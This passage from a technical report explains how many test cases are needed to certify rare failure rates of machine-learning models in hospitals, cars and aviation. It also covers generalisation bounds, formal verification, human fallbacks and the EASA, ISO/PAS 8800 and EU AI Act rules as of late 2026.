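A model that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 200,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 cases without a failure. Even with a true rate of 1 in a million, the chance is 74%.

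Comparing two models usually takes more cases. If their failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000 takes about 470,000 cases per model, with 47 failures expected from one and 24 from the other. For the deaths in the hospital's table, the formula gives 3.9 million patients per model.

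Running both models on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. If the better model fails only where the worse one also fails, about 157,000 shared cases are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000. If their failures are unrelated, sharing cases reduces the number needed by almost nothing.

Choosing the cases deliberately helps more. To distinguish a 10% error rate with one model from a 20% error rate with the other on the one-in-a-thousand reaction, the hospital needs about 200 patients who had the reaction. Finding them by random sampling would take about 200,000 patients, four times as many as the hospital has on record. It would do better to ask other hospitals for 200 records of the reaction.

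Testing many models on the same cases makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, warn that developers who do this without careful control may invalidate their guarantees. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of models. With 20 models, each would have to pass 600,000 cases without a failure instead of 300,000. The hospital should therefore use validation data to narrow the grid and take only one or two models to the final test.

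The same arithmetic applies to driving. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as a trial, a company's cars would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that they have a lower death rate. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take six years to drive that far. To show that a larger model has half the death rate of a smaller one, the fleet would have to drive 4.7 billion miles with each model, which would take 94 years per model.

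The company would replace its software many times before then, and a clean record for one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. Developers therefore can't choose a model size by counting deaths. They have to compare more common failures, such as minor collisions and near misses, and assume that deaths rise and fall with them. That assumption is often reasonable, but a larger model could make fewer small mistakes and just as many fatal ones.

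### Tests that resemble one another

Suppose the 300,000 cases are camera frames from 1,000 drives, with 300 frames from each. Frames from one drive share the same road, weather and light, so a model that copes with one will probably cope with the next. A common approximation is

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 300,000 frames are worth about 9,700 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,200. If the frames in each drive always succeed or fail together, the bound is 1 in 333. The formula is a rough guide for rare failures, but it shows how quickly a large test can shrink.

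All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI driven vehicles* describes simulated tests that expose a driving system to millions of unusual cases overnight. If those cases are variations on 50 scenarios written by the same engineers, they may provide little more evidence than 50 tests.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a car passes 300,000 independent trials without a failure, but only 1% of them were in snow. Those 3,000 trials are consistent with a failure rate in snow as high as 1 in 1,000. If the company then starts a service where it snows 10% of the time, the upper bound on the overall rate rises to 1 in 10,000, ten times the original figure. The trials give no bound for a condition they did not include.

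EASA suggests looking for missing conditions by dividing the range of operating conditions into boxes and counting the data points in each. But six measurements with ten ranges each make a million boxes, and the hospital's 50,000 records could fill at most 5% of them. Many of the empty boxes would describe patients who can't exist, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide which gaps matter. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), a project for EASA, tested several ways to assess coverage and found none that measured it directly without expert analysis.

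### What theoretical bounds can certify

Since large tests are so expensive, it would help to have a guarantee from theory. A generalisation bound limits how far a model's error on new cases can exceed its error on the training data. EASA's guidance calls for such bounds and gives this classic example, which holds with probability of at least 1 − δ:

gap < √[(d × log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. It measures capacity, and for typical neural networks it grows at least as fast as the number of weights. With δ set to 0.05, the hospital would get these guarantees:

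| VC dimension | Largest gap with 50,000 records | Records needed for a gap of one percentage point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 12 percentage points | 12 million |
| 10,000 | 68 percentage points | 1.2 billion |
| 1 million | No useful guarantee | 124 billion |

A simple linear model with about 100 inputs belongs in the top row, and a network with a million weights belongs in the bottom row at best. Even the top row is far too loose to show a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

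EASA examined this problem with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, in their first joint project, which ended in 2020. Drawing on that work, EASA concludes in its guidance that generalisation bounds for large models are often too loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data.

A loose VC bound is not evidence that a large network will do badly, because the bound has to cover every function the network could represent, including ones that only memorise the training data, and training finds only some of these functions. The larger networks that did better on new game levels would have had looser bounds than the smaller ones.

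Newer methods produce tighter bounds, for example by showing that a large network behaves almost like a much smaller, compressed one. Galibert and colleagues applied a selection of bounds to aviation tasks and got precise results for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. They also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a developer who relied on them could choose the worse model.

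In the meantime, EASA points to bounds that developers calculate from a separate test set and that don't depend on the model's complexity. For example, with 5,000 independent test patients, the hospital could be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most 1.7 percentage points above the measured one. The 3/n rule is a bound of the same kind, so a larger model needs no more test cases than a smaller one to show the same failure rate. But all these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the data.

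### Why proofs favour small networks

Formal verification avoids that assumption by trying to prove a statement about every input in a given range. One of its standard test cases is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that chooses its advice from large lookup tables. Engineers have trained neural networks to replace the tables because networks use much less memory. The best-known set has 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. A typical property is that the network never rates "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

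Each hidden unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. If a verifier knew which units did which, the network would reduce to an easily checked linear formula. But 300 units have about 10^90 combinations, and 3,000 units have about 10^903. Verification tools can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of units.

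Approximation makes it practical to verify larger networks. One approach, abstract interpretation, tracks the range of values each unit could take. Suppose two units always carry the same number, between −1 and 1, and the next unit outputs their difference. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks the two ranges separately gives a range of −2 to 2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the method may fail to prove that a large network is safe even when it is. More precise approximations reduce the errors but take more computing.

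Galibert and colleagues found that most of the robustness and stability properties that tools could verify in 2024 were local, apart from some cases with few inputs. A local proof might show that slight changes in brightness cannot alter a network's answer for one image. Proving this for a thousand images covers only those images and their close variants.

Unlike the hospital, ACAS Xu has plentiful training examples, because its lookup tables specify the right advice at every point they contain. A larger network could fit these examples more closely. The main reason to keep the network small is to make it easier to verify, not to avoid overfitting.

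Even so, the hospital could try to use the same tools to prove a few simple properties, such as that the risk score never falls when a patient's blood oxygen drops into the dangerous range and everything else stays the same. If the network is small and uses few measurements, it may be possible to prove this for every possible patient. But the property has to be defined in terms of the inputs, and nobody can write a formula that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

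Developers can also shrink a large network by distillation or by removing connections before verifying it. EASA's guidance requires them to assess how such changes affect the model's behaviour, so they can't rely on tests of the original. The smaller model may lose some of the original's safety benefits, as Waymo's distilled driving model did.

### Fallbacks have failure rates too

A deployed model needs a way to detect conditions for which its developers have no evidence. Cima and colleagues consider it essential to check that incoming data still resembles the development data. When the check fails, a simpler controller or a person can take over.

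Suppose a model fails in 1 case out of 10,000, a monitor catches 99% of the failures, and a person recovers from 90% of those caught. The monitor misses 1% of the failures and the person fails to recover from another 9.9%, so the whole system fails in about 1 case out of 92,000. A perfect monitor would improve this only to 1 in 100,000, while raising the person's recovery rate to 99% would improve it to about 1 in 500,000.

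A larger model could make the person who serves as its fallback perform worse, because if the model fails less often, that person gets less practice and may pay less attention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the larger model fails half as often but the person's success rate falls from 90% to 75%. The system would then fail in about 1 case out of 78,000, which is more often than before. Developers should therefore test each model together with its fallback.

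In theory, testing the model and the person separately saves a lot of work. About 30,000 cases without a failure show that the model fails less than once in 10,000, and 30 successful handovers show that the person fails less than once in 10. Multiplying these limits gives a combined failure rate below 1 in 100,000, with overall confidence of about 90%.

However, the handovers have to take place in cases where the model really fails, and a model with no recorded failures has provided none. If the model fails once in 10,000 cases, collecting 30 real failures takes about 300,000 cases, as many as testing the whole system. Developers therefore stage failures in a simulator and have to argue that these are as hard to handle as real ones. Staged failures may be easier because a driver in a test expects something to happen. In real use, the driver and the model can also fail at the same time, for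 example when thick fog blinds both the driver and the camera.

The warning must come early enough to act on, unlike the disagreement between critics in CoinRun, which was most informative just before the agent died. False alarms must also be rare enough that people take the warnings seriously. If the monitor raises an alarm in 1 in 1,000 harmless cases, there will be about ten false alarms for every real failure. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The agency suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

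### Standards and law in late 2026

EASA has no binding rules specific to AI yet. It published its first proposal, covering systems that assist or cooperate with people, in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA still had to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft update to its guidance to cover reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. The 2024 guidance excludes systems that continue to learn while in use.

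The main document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization. It covers how to build a safety argument for machine learning in cars. The current edition is from December 2024. The specification is not a law, but regulators or customers may expect manufacturers to follow it.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, was in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It delays the requirements, which include Articles 10 and 15, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for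 AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements apply.

| Document | Data coverage | Robustness | Limit on model size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EASA's 2024 guidance | Complete and representative for the conditions of use, with an independent test set | Tests with edge cases, unfamiliar inputs and deliberately misleading ones | None, but developers must weigh bias against variance |
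| ISO/PAS 8800 | A separate set of requirements for data | Evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, including from simulation | None in its stated scope |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Relevant, representative and as complete and free of errors as possible, with a search for gaps | Appropriate accuracy and resilience to errors throughout the system's life, with backups as one option | None |

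EASA's guidance comes closest to stating a preference about model size. It allows developers to choose a simpler model with higher bias if it meets the performance targets, because simpler models are usually easier to train and explain and may generalise better. The experiments with tuned regularisation give only limited support to the claim about generalisation. They are more consistent with EASA's usual rule of choosing the model with the lowest validation error, provided the developer also checks performance on rare groups.

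The proposed aviation rules are unlikely to limit model size, since Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes their requirements as independent of technology. ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves out the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. The ISO draft from August 2024 has a section on choosing the type of AI and its architecture, where a manufacturer would have to justify a larger model. The AI Act uses training compute as a threshold for extra duties on general-purpose models, but this threshold does not cap their size.

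None of these documents specifies how many tests are needed to choose between two models. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify which tools or processes developers should use to meet its objectives. This allows developers to use better methods, but they and the regulator have to agree on what counts as enough evidence for each system.

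Articles 10 and 15 also won't apply directly to every safety-critical product. Aircraft and cars come under their own safety laws, which is why EASA is writing aviation rules based on the Act's requirements. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a similar arrangement. Ståhl and Romani (2026) write in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the separate machinery law. They give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that until the safeguards are in place, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but those standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.
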